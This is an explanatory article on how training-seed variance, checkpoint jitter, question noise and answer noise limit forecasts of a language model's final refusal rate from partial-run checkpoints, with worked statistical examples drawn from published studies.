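# Random-seed variance and evaluation noise in forecasts of a model's behaviour from its training checkpoints

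## What a forecast from checkpoints assumes, and where chance enters

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and program code. After each batch, the training software changes the weights slightly so that the network predicts the next token better, and each such change is called a step. In post-training, a later and much shorter stage, developers train the model on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Most of an assistant's habits, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests, come from this stage. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,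 which they can test much as they would test a finished model.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents one such training process from start to finish. The Japanese model, with 8 billion parameters, went through 3.5 million steps of pretraining on about 10.5 trillion tokens. "Mid-training" on a further 1.2 trillion tokens added questions with answers and lengthened the texts the model can handle before post-training began. A process this long leaves a lot of time for something to go wrong, and a developer who could predict the finished model's behaviour from a checkpoint could stop or correct a bad run early. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of prediction as the first test of whether a science of AI is making progress. They regard it as routine for loss (the model's average error in predicting text), which laboratories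 forecast from model size and computing budget, but as an open challenge for safety-relevant behaviour.

A hypothetical developer plans to pretrain a model for 500,000 steps and wants to know how often the finished model will refuse harmful requests. She saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues whatever text it receives, so she gives a copy of each checkpoint the same brief post-training, then tests it on the same 300 harmful requests and records the share it refuses. The requests and the rule for counting refusals form a small benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Halfway through the run, she has 50 results. They fluctuate, but the trend has risen to about 60 percent, and extending a line through them to the last step gives a forecast of 85 percent.

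The recipe is everything fixed before training: the data, the network's architecture, the length of training and the settings of the training software. A run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish. The recipe leaves the network's starting weights and the order of the texts to chance. Software chooses both with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. A new seed can also change the contents of the training sequences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly with software that shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produced training sequences that did not appear in the other seeds' runs.

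### Two forecasting questions

The developer's graph raises two similar questions. One is whether this run will end where its curve is heading, and the other is whether another run of the same recipe would end there too. It is easy to answer one with evidence for the other.

The distinction goes back at least to *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, an early and widely used language model from Google. Most published findings about BERT rested on a handful of released checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues pointed out that such findings hold for the artifact, meaning the particular trained model, while researchers often wanted to make claims about the procedure that produced it. To make claims about the procedure testable, they trained 25 BERTs that differed in initial weights and data order.

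Someone about to release the model from this run needs to answer only the first question. If that model refuses 85 percent of harmful requests, it doesn't matter to its users that another seed would have produced one that refuses 60 percent. The second question matters to a laboratory that copies the recipe, to a developer who must restart from scratch, and to anyone who offers the curve as evidence that the recipe yields safe models. It can also affect the answer to the first without the developer noticing, because extending a curve requires some idea of how such curves usually continue, and that idea tends to come from earlier runs. A developer who relies on the shape of an earlier curve is assuming that runs of the recipe resemble one another.

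What counts as noise therefore depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who average over seeds have made a choice, often without noticing: they have declared the peculiarities of each seed to be no part of what they want to explain. They find the same confusion in research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Some methods there ask what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained, others ask what the one existing model owes to each example, and papers often mix up the two. In the imagined run, the luck of the initial weights is already present in every point on the graph. For a forecast of this run it is part of what the developer is measuring. For a forecast of the next run it may be the largest unknown. (The first question is not free of chance either, since half of the training is still to come.)

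Settling the second question requires several runs of the same recipe, but the developer of a very large model usually has only one. The larger model in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Nobody repeats a run of that size ten times to measure how much the results vary. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Signal and Noise* that training even a few large models is too expensive in most development work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on rebuilding AI systems from their published ingredients, names the cost of retraining as a particular obstacle for language models. Studies of repeated runs have therefore stayed small. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the seed for the initial weights, and DeepSeek's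 model is more than two hundred times that size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger models.

A single run gives only one final score, and Sellam and colleagues make the formal point that the variance contributed by the pretraining seed can't be estimated from one trained model. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help, because all the checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order. Even a very smooth curve is therefore weak evidence about where a second run would end up. The developer has to take an estimate of between-run variation from smaller models and assume that it applies to her model, which she can't check with her one run.

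### Four sources of variation

Chance affects the developer's forecast in four places. The first is the variation between runs just described. Repeating the recipe with a new seed will produce a somewhat different final refusal rate.

Within a single run, the score also moves from one checkpoint to the next, which is called checkpoint jitter. The refusal rate might be 62 percent at step 245,000 and 57 percent at step 250,000 without any lasting change in the model, because each step shifts the weights slightly and some requests lie close to the border between refusal and compliance. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. Jitter takes little extra work to observe because the checkpoints already exist, and averaging over neighbouring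 checkpoints reduces it. The imagined developer's brief post-training of each checkpoint adds some jitter too, because it involves random choices.

The choice of questions also affects the measured refusal rate. The 300 requests are a sample from the countless harmful requests that users could send, and another 300, equally well chosen, would give a different rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise; a plainer name is question noise. Wang points out that a training curve never shows it. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so if the sample happens to be easy, the whole curve sits too high, even if it looks perfectly smooth. Using the same requests each time helps a developer who only wants to know whether refusals rose between two checkpoints, since much of the luck of the sample cancels out. But a forecast that the finished model will refuse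 85 percent of harmful requests is about requests in general, so it keeps the full error, which only more questions can reduce.

The last source of chance is answer noise. A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so it may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. A developer who collects one answer per request measures the luck of those draws along with the model's tendencies. Asking several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Wang notes that making the model always choose its most likely token removes the randomness but also changes the average score, so the developer would be measuring something slightly different. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found that answer noise usually exceeded question noise, so repeated sampling often improves precision considerably.

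Wang's term "prediction noise" is broader than answer noise and can include variation from training seeds and training steps. In a forecast it is better to keep these sources separate, mainly because sampling another answer to each request takes minutes of computing, while adding another seed takes a whole training run.

Two runs with the same seed generally give different results on ordinary hardware. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with which part of the chip finishes first. *DASH* (2026), a study of attention, which is one of the main operations in a language model, repeated the same calculation of the weight adjustments ten times. The results differed by amounts on the order of 0.0001 with the usual software, but were identical to the last bit with software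 that fixes the order of addition.

Differences this small matter because training amplifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.22 when only the low-level arithmetic varied. They then changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten points, though by the end of training the two were again within about a tenth of a point of each other. Over many repetitions, these one-bit changes produced roughly as much final variation as any other source. A small language model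 of an older design showed the same pattern. Both networks were tiny by present standards, so the sources may not contribute nearly equally in a model with a trillion parameters, but the amplification is not specific to small networks.

Developers can remove much of hardware nondeterminism through engineering. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level routines to fix the order of addition, chiefly so that they could trace faults in training. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software version, but exact agreement across different types of processor or newer versions is generally not guaranteed. A deterministic system lets a developer replay one run exactly, but she can't learn from the replay where another seed would have led. Hardware nondeterminism is best counted as one more contributor to between-run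 variation.

The repairs that large runs need probably also depend on chance. During the training of DeepSeek's models, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that detects such a spike, returns to a slightly earlier state and trains for a while in a modified mode before going back to normal. A second run of the same recipe would presumably have spikes at different times, and so spend different stretches of training in the modified mode.

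### Noise and systematic error

All the variation described so far is noise, which scatters results around some centre and would average out over enough runs, checkpoints, questions or answers. A forecast can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and averaging does not remove that error.

The clearest case is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers commonly keep it high for most of pretraining and lower it near the end. DeepSeek held it constant for most of the run and then reduced it to a tenth. Liu and colleagues also held it constant, but to get finished models partway through, they split off branches ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero only on those branches while the main run continued. Scores on their two benchmark suites rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall on each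 branch, and rose sharply again when the final reduction began after about 10 trillion tokens.

The older cosine schedule has the same problem, even though it lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine schedule understates how good a model could be after the same number of tokens, because a schedule planned to finish at that point would have lowered the learning rate further by then.

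Suppose the developer keeps her learning rate constant until the last tenth of the run. If she averages neighbouring checkpoints, adds thousands of requests and samples fifty answers to each, she will get a very precise estimate of how the model behaves before the learning rate falls, but the finished model may behave differently. General abilities usually improve during that final stage, but higher benchmark scores do not guarantee that the model will also refuse more often.

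Changes in the training data create a similar problem. Liu and colleagues increased the share of mathematics and code after 6.3 trillion tokens, and later added conversations and instructions. A checkpoint from before such a change cannot reflect its effects. There is direct evidence that late data affect refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the final 500 million tokens, which were ordinary web text in one branch and safety-related text in the other. A test made before that final window would have given the same result for both branches. Both were then trained identically on a new task and learned it equally well, reaching about 40 percent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 18.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and by 10.5 in the safety-text branch. The experiment used only three seeds, though the safety-text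 branch kept more of its refusals on every benchmark.

Repeated runs would not expose this kind of error. If a developer tests ten runs of the same recipe at the halfway mark, their refusal rates may agree closely and still all miss the final value by a similar amount, because every run has the same drop in learning rate and change of data still to come. The developer has to bring the checkpoint closer to the finished model before testing it, for instance by lowering the learning rate on a branch and training that branch on the data planned for the end, or measure the gap on an earlier, completed run.

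## A statistical model of a forecast from one run

The imagined developer's refusal curve mixes several kinds of variation, and a short equation keeps them apart. Her measured score at step t is a sum of four parts:

score(t) = A(t) + D + J(t) + M(t)

A(t) is the recipe's average trajectory over a very large number of runs. D is this run's lasting deviation from that average, caused by its seed. J(t) is checkpoint jitter. M(t) is measurement error, made up of question noise and answer noise.

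She can't separate A(t) from D using one curve. The slow-moving trend contains both, along with any measurement error that stays the same from checkpoint to checkpoint. If the trend passes through 60 percent at the halfway mark, the recipe's average there may be 60 percent, or it may be 55 percent with this run 5 points above it. The scatter around the trend contains jitter and the part of the measurement error that changes with each measurement. She can separate these two fairly easily by testing one checkpoint repeatedly, since its weights don't change and any movement in the score must come from the measurement.

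A forecaster may be able to learn something about D from jitter. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with more jitter across a run's last checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for runs that differed in initial weights and 0.86 for runs that differed in data order. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to another accounts for. This relation is useful for choosing a benchmark, but it is a poor guide to the size of D for a particular recipe.

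### What a checkpoint has already settled

Treating D as a fixed number is a simplification, because a run acquires its deviation in the course of training. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, describes this more exactly. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), and it is convenient because the variances of independent sources add up. Let F be the finished model's refusal rate and C the complete state of the run at step t, meaning the weights and everything else the training software needs in order to continue. Over many runs of the recipe,

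Var(F) = Var(E[F | C]) + E[Var(F | C)]

Here E[F | C] is the average final rate over all the ways training could continue from that checkpoint. The first term is the variance of this average across runs, which is the variation that the checkpoint at step t already explains. The second term is the average variance among continuations of a single checkpoint, which is the variation still undecided at step t. The explained share rises from zero before training starts to one at the last step, and it never falls along the way because later training can't change the random events that have already happened.

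Suppose final refusal rates across runs have an SD of 3 points, or a variance of 9. If continuations of a typical halfway checkpoint end with an SD of 1 point, their variance is 1, so eight ninths of the variation is settled by the middle of training. If they end with an SD of 2.1 points, about half is settled by then. The developer's curve would look much the same in both cases. Measuring the unsettled part requires a branched run, which continues the same checkpoint several times with different randomness from that point on.

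The developer also can't forecast as well as the formula suggests. C contains every weight in the network, but she has only a score on 300 requests, so her curve explains less of the final variation than C does. Two checkpoints with the same refusal rate can still have different rates at the end of training.

### Question noise and answer noise

Wang applies the same law to the test itself. If a model refuses request i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities, the variance of a single scored answer is

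p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is question noise, since it depends on how much the requests differ, and the second is answer noise. Dividing the total by the number of requests, n, and taking the square root gives the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For a refusal rate of 60 percent on 300 requests, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 54.5 to 65.5 percent. With one answer per request, the binomial formula covers both kinds of noise, so adding answer noise separately counts it twice.

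Extra answers per question reduce only the second term, answer noise. In Miller's example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so question noise makes up one third of the variance and answer noise two thirds. Collecting two answers per question instead of one removes a third of the total variance, four answers remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. In a true-or-false version of the example, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if it previously had a better than even chance of doing so, and always gets the others wrong. This eliminates answer noise but triples the variance between questions.

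The binomial formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If the developer's 300 requests are really 30 requests in ten wordings each, a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the other nine, so she has much less evidence than 300 independent requests would give her. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it.

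Using a second language model to decide which answers count as refusals adds another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a benchmark score into contributions from the system under test, the question, the judge and their combinations. A judge may consistently score one system's style of answering too generously, and only adding judges, not questions, reduces that error. A constant bias of this kind would raise every point on a training curve by the same amount. If the model's style changed during training, the bias could change too, and the developer might mistake that change for a trend in refusals.

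Question noise is hidden in the trend in the same way, because every checkpoint answers the same 300 requests. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions and two models that always give the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and repeating the test would give the same scores every time. But a fresh sample of 100 questions would move either score by about 5, so the gap is not reliable evidence that the second model is better. New training seeds don't reveal this error either if every run takes the same test. This may be partly why *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* found that scores usually varied much less across seeds than the 95 percent interval for one model would suggest.

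For comparisons, shared questions are an advantage. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov, is large when both models find the same questions hard. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question and so benefits from the last term. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes half the variance that comes from the questions when both vary equally; Miller reports a reduction of one third for this case, from 1/6 to 1/9.

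 That looks like a slip in the arithmetic, because the covariance in the example is 1/24, and 1/6 minus twice 1/24 is 1/12.

Wang shows how much this can matter using two training curves for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. Models A and B started from the same checkpoint and then trained differently. B scored higher at every step, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing the tasks gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

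Wang estimates that question noise in this comparison was about a sixth as large as prediction noise, the broader category that includes answer noise and can include jitter. Averaging five results divides the variance from prediction noise by five, which should cut the total standard error by a factor of about 2.1, close to the observed change. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct and incorrect answers, so the ratio of question noise to prediction noise may be different for refusals.

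A z-score of 3.5 is strong evidence that this trained model B beat this trained model A, but much weaker evidence that B's training method would win again with new seeds. Random variation in a training run affects results on every task, so averaging over tasks cannot remove it. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more pairs differed significantly than noise from sampling questions and answers would produce, while on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fewer did.

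### A worked forecast

The following example is hypothetical. Suppose the developer tests every fifth checkpoint, so that she has a score for each 5 percent of training. The scores follow a straight line, and their scatter around it, the residual SD, is 2 points. She fits a line to the scores so far and extends it to the end of training. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of course notes, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty:

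SD of forecast error = s × √[1 + 1/n + (T − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here s is the residual SD, n the number of scores, xᵢ the point in training at which she took the i-th score, x̄ the average of those points, and T the end of training. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the final score. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further she extends the line.

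| | Half the run seen | 80 percent seen |
|---|---|---|
| Scores available (n) | 10 | 16 |
| Average position (x̄) | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Height term (1/n) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Slope term | 2.55 | 0.39 |
| SD of forecast error | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 95 percent interval | ± 8.8 points | ± 5.2 points |

The intervals are a little wider than twice the SD because she estimates the scatter from only a few scores. Halfway through the run, a forecast of 85 percent refusals has an interval from about 76 to 94 percent. Roughly 70 percent of the variance comes from the slope term, so waiting narrows the interval a great deal. By 80 percent of the way through, the slope term contributes less variance than the scatter in the final score.

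These figures apply to the score the finished model would get on the same 300 requests. If question noise has an SD of 2 points, a halfway forecast about harmful requests in general has an SD of about 4.3, since the variances add. The formula also assumes that D has stopped changing. If finished runs vary with an SD of 3 points and half of that variance comes from changes after the midpoint, the SD for the same 300 requests rises from 3.8 to about 4.4, not counting any error in the slope from earlier drift.

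### Forecasting a different run

Now suppose she wants to predict the final score of another run of the recipe, and that lasting deviations have an SD of 3 points. The run she has watched differs from the recipe's average by its own D, and the new run will differ by another. Both deviations add to the error:

√(3.8² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.7 points

Waiting helps much less here. The SD is still 4.9 after she has seen 80 percent of the first run, and about 4.8 after she has seen all of it. To do substantially better, she would need more runs to estimate the recipe's average more accurately. Even a perfect estimate of that average would leave the new run's own deviation of 3 points.

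The figure of 3 points has to be estimated from repeated runs, and the spread of their final scores may overstate it. Each run gets a slightly different set of borderline questions right, so scores on a fixed test vary even if the runs are equally good in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, separated this effect from general differences between runs by training small image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy on the test set had an SD of 0.15 percentage points. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have an SD of 0.033 points.

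Jordan's estimator takes the variance of scores across runs and subtracts the variance that would arise if each run's errors on different questions were independent. In the refusal example, suppose ten runs' final scores on the 300 requests have an SD of 3 points, and the share of runs that refuse a given request is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. Independent errors would produce an SD of about 2.4 points, so the true differences between runs would have an SD of about 1.9 points.

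It is risky to assume that safety tests behave like Jordan's main experiments, because Jordan found two exceptions. The first was unstable training. When Jordan trained the larger version of BERT on a sentence-comparison task 1,000 times, true accuracy had an SD of about 2.1 points, ten times the SD for the smaller version. The second was a test that differed from the training data. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs had a true SD of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Harmful requests in a chat format are unlike most pretraining text, so refusal rates may well vary more between runs, as accuracy on sketches did.

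### Where the assumptions fail

Penn State's notes restrict the formula to points within the range of the data. In a partial run, the end of training is always outside that range, so the forecast depends on the line continuing beyond the data, and the formula has no term for the possibility that it won't.

The formula also assumes that the residuals are independent. If the developer used all 50 checkpoints from the first half of training instead of ten, the formula would give a forecast SD of 2.5 points instead of 3.8. Part of that improvement is probably illusory, because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights. A score above the line at one checkpoint is likely to be above it at the next, so 50 such scores contain less information than 50 independent ones.

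Penn State's *Time Series & Autocorrelation* explains that a line fitted to data with correlated residuals is still right on average, but that the usual formulas can seriously understate its uncertainty. Kirchner's *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (1996) states that when the correlation between successive residuals reaches about 0.6, the true standard error of the slope is more than twice the calculated one. Doubling the uncertainty of the line in the halfway example would raise the forecast SD from 3.8 to 6.8 points and widen the 95 percent interval to about 16 points either way.

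The Durbin-Watson statistic tests for correlation between successive residuals. It is near 2 when they are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. With ten scores, it will detect only strong correlation.

In the extreme case, the series has no trend at all because it is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that fitting a line to a random walk gives an R² of around 0.44 however long the series is. A common correction for correlated residuals only partly removed the tendency to find trends that weren't there. So if a model's refusal rate has drifted upwards for half a training run, a line could fit it reasonably well without giving the developer any basis for a forecast.

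Curvature is hard to detect. Suppose refusals rise by 4 points each time the amount of training doubles, with no noise. The ten scores from the first half all lie within 3 points of a straight line, and a residual SD of 2 points would easily hide the bend. Yet the line, extended to the end of the run, overshoots the final value by nearly 11 points, which is outside the 95 percent interval. The developer can fit a curve instead, but she must choose its shape, and half a run may not contain enough information to choose well.

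Some changes are too abrupt to forecast with any smooth curve. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small language models, for the ability to copy a repeated random sequence. The models' advantage on repeated text was 0.022 after 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 at the next public checkpoint. Extending the earlier scores would not have predicted the jump, but an internal measurement of how strongly parts of the network attend to the previous token had already risen to about ten times its baseline. All five sets of models made the jump at about the same point. Each configuration had only one run, so the public checkpoints could not show how much the timing varies between seeds.

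A rising straight line, if extended far enough, will forecast a refusal rate above 100 percent. Fitting the line to the log-odds (the logarithm of refusals divided by compliances) prevents this, though the log-odds are undefined if a checkpoint refuses everything. The scatter in the rates also shrinks near 0 and 100 percent, which violates the equal-variance assumption in the formula for the error bars.

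Rare failures are a particular problem for safety tests. If the finished model will comply with one harmful request in a thousand, a test of 300 requests will find no failures about three times in four. The binomial standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising, runs from 0 to about 1.3 percent in that case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. It found that with 100 questions, standard 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

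An SD of 3 points for D is a useful summary only if runs cluster around their average. If half the runs of a recipe end near 30 percent refusals and half near 90, the average is about 60, and a forecast centred there will be off by about 30 points for every run.

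## Repeated pretraining runs: how far models of one recipe diverge

The worked forecast assumed that finished runs of a recipe have an SD of 3 points around their average. The MultiBERTs of 2021, an early set of repeated runs, showed that a single SD may not be enough, because on one task the models differed widely in gender bias despite having nearly equal accuracy.

### Similar accuracy, unequal bias

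Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 BERTs for two million steps, which took about four and a half days per run on 16 of Google's chips. BERT learns to fill in words hidden from a passage. Researchers then adapt it to a task by training it, or a small component added on top, with examples of that task.

In the main case study, models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences covered 60 occupations and came in versions with male, female and neutral pronouns. If a model links "she" to a nurse more readily than to a doctor, it has a gender preference for those occupations. Sellam and colleagues measured the correlation between these preferences and American statistics on the share of men and women in each job. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

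Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one BERT model could have reported almost no bias or a great deal, depending on the seed.

Some of that range came from the added component, which also starts from random weights. Sellam and colleagues trained it five times on each BERT and averaged the results for each, and the 25 averages had an SD of 0.11. When they instead averaged groups of five results drawn at random from the whole pool, the SD was only 0.05. Results from the same BERT therefore resembled one another, and most of the variation came from pretraining.

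This shows that the BERTs behaved differently on these 60 occupations, but 60 is a small sample. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.45 measured on 60 independent items has a standard error of about 0.10, nearly as large as the SD across seeds. Testing every seed on the same occupations cancels only part of that error in comparisons between seeds, because two equally biased models can still differ by chance on particular occupations.

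Van der Wal and colleagues had the same difficulty with their Pythia models. Models of every size developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time, between steps 100 and 1,000, but the bias scores varied widely across seeds. They suspected that the tests were unreliable, perhaps because of their small size or poor items, and that the models' actual biases differed less than the scores. Neither study shows how much of the spread would remain in a larger test. A developer who finds that refusal rates vary between seeds also has to ask how much of that variation would remain if she tested more than 300 requests.

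### Separating the luck of seeds from the luck of questions

Sellam and colleagues designed a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, to account for both kinds of luck together. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a result by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already in hand. Resampling the test questions alone would leave out the luck of the seeds, so the Multi-Bootstrap resamples the runs as well. Suppose the developer has trained ten runs of her recipe and tested each on the same 300 requests. She would proceed as follows:

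1. Arrange the results in a table with one row for each run and one column for each request.
2. Draw ten runs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw 300 requests in the same way, and use this one draw for every run.
4. Compute the average refusal rate over the chosen rows and columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

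To compare two recipes, she computes the difference between their averages at step 4. If each model of the second recipe began as a copy of a model of the first, she uses the same draw of runs for both, which preserves the benefit of pairing. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, she draws the runs separately and shares only the draw of requests.

The case study shows how resampling only the seeds or only the occupations, rather than both, can make a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias by swapping male and female pronouns in the training text. Continuing to train each of the 25 BERTs on swapped text for 50,000 steps lowered the average bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001 in the paired analysis. (The p-value here is the share of resampled results in which the difference had the opposite sign.) Training 25 new models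 on swapped text from the start lowered the correlation further, to 0.19, but the p-value for that extra improvement was 0.13, too high to rule out chance. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, and with that figure alone they might have reported a clear improvement.

The resulting interval describes the recipe's average bias, not the bias of the next run. With 25 seeds, seed variation contributes a standard error of only about 0.02 to the average, but the bias of the next BERT run would still vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.11.

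The method also needs a fair number of runs, because resampling n seeds puts the variance they contribute to an average at only (n − 1)/n of its true value. The estimate is too low by a negligible 4 percent with 25 seeds, but by a third with three.

Models that share a name can differ for reasons other than the seed. Google's original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new ones on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading test. On the harder version of that reading test, the 95 percent interval for the new models' average lead was 1.9 to 2.9 points. Sellam and colleagues reproduced the recipe only approximately, because they trained for twice as many steps and could not obtain the exact original training text. A laboratory that copies a published recipe faces this kind of discrepancy as well as variation between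 runs.

### How much final scores vary

The ten runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* are more recent and larger. Each trained a model with the 7-billion-parameter design of Meta's Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens. The table lists final scores in percent on HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (programming problems) and COPA (questions about causes and effects). The binomial standard errors are calculated from the means and the numbers of questions.

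| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | SD across runs | Binomial standard error | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, scoring the answer text | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.1 | 0.56 |

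The difference between two runs of this recipe would have an SD of about 0.17 points on HellaSwag and 2.9 on COPA. Much of the contrast comes from test length. Each COPA question is worth one point, so an SD of 2.04 means a typical run got about two questions more or fewer right than the average. Jordan's correction for borderline questions would probably remove much of that variation.

Standard MMLU, in which the model picks the letter A, B, C or D, is the only row where runs varied more than the binomial formula would suggest. The models were still guessing. Independent guesses on 14,042 four-option questions would produce an SD of 0.37 points, and with only ten runs, an observed SD of 0.49 is compatible with that. The ten runs had similar scores because none of them could do the task, so the similarity is no evidence of how closely they would agree once they could. When the researchers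 trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score on standard MMLU jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The alternative form, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, showed progress much earlier. A safety test on which every early checkpoint scores near zero has the same defect as standard MMLU, and agreement between seeds at that stage is no evidence that they will agree later.

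The last column, monotonicity, measures how steadily a score rises within a run. It is a Kendall rank correlation computed over every pair of the run's 21 checkpoints. Ignoring ties, it equals the share of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. HellaSwag's 0.99 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in nearly every pair. It did so in about 78 percent of pairs on COPA (0.56) and in about 55 percent on MMLU (0.09), where the result is little better than chance. A forecaster has no trend to extend on a test with very low monotonicity.

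Part of the unsteadiness comes from marking answers as either right or wrong. A continuous score uses the probability the model gives to an answer, so it can show progress before the model's first choice changes. With continuous scores, monotonicity rose from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA and from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, but fell from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers also reported that continuous scores greatly increased the signal-to-noise ratio, which they defined as the mean score divided by the SD across seeds. It would be more useful to compare the spread between models with the noise in one model's scores. By the researchers' definition, the ratio rose from 39 to 662 on COPA and from 608 to 1,921 on HellaSwag. These figures overstate the benefit of continuous scores because the mean includes what a model would get by guessing. On COPA, the continuous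 mean was 0.538, and chance is 0.5. With chance subtracted from the mean, the ratio rises from about 14 to 46 on COPA but falls from about 390 to 230 on HellaSwag. Continuous scores seem most useful on short tests, where each right-or-wrong mark has a large effect on the result. In a refusal test, the developer could record the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, though the model may still go on to comply.

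An SD calculated from a handful of runs is a rough estimate. If final scores follow a normal distribution, the true SD could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the value measured from ten runs. For the 3 points in the developer's forecast, that means a true SD between about 2 and 5.5 points. With three runs, the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

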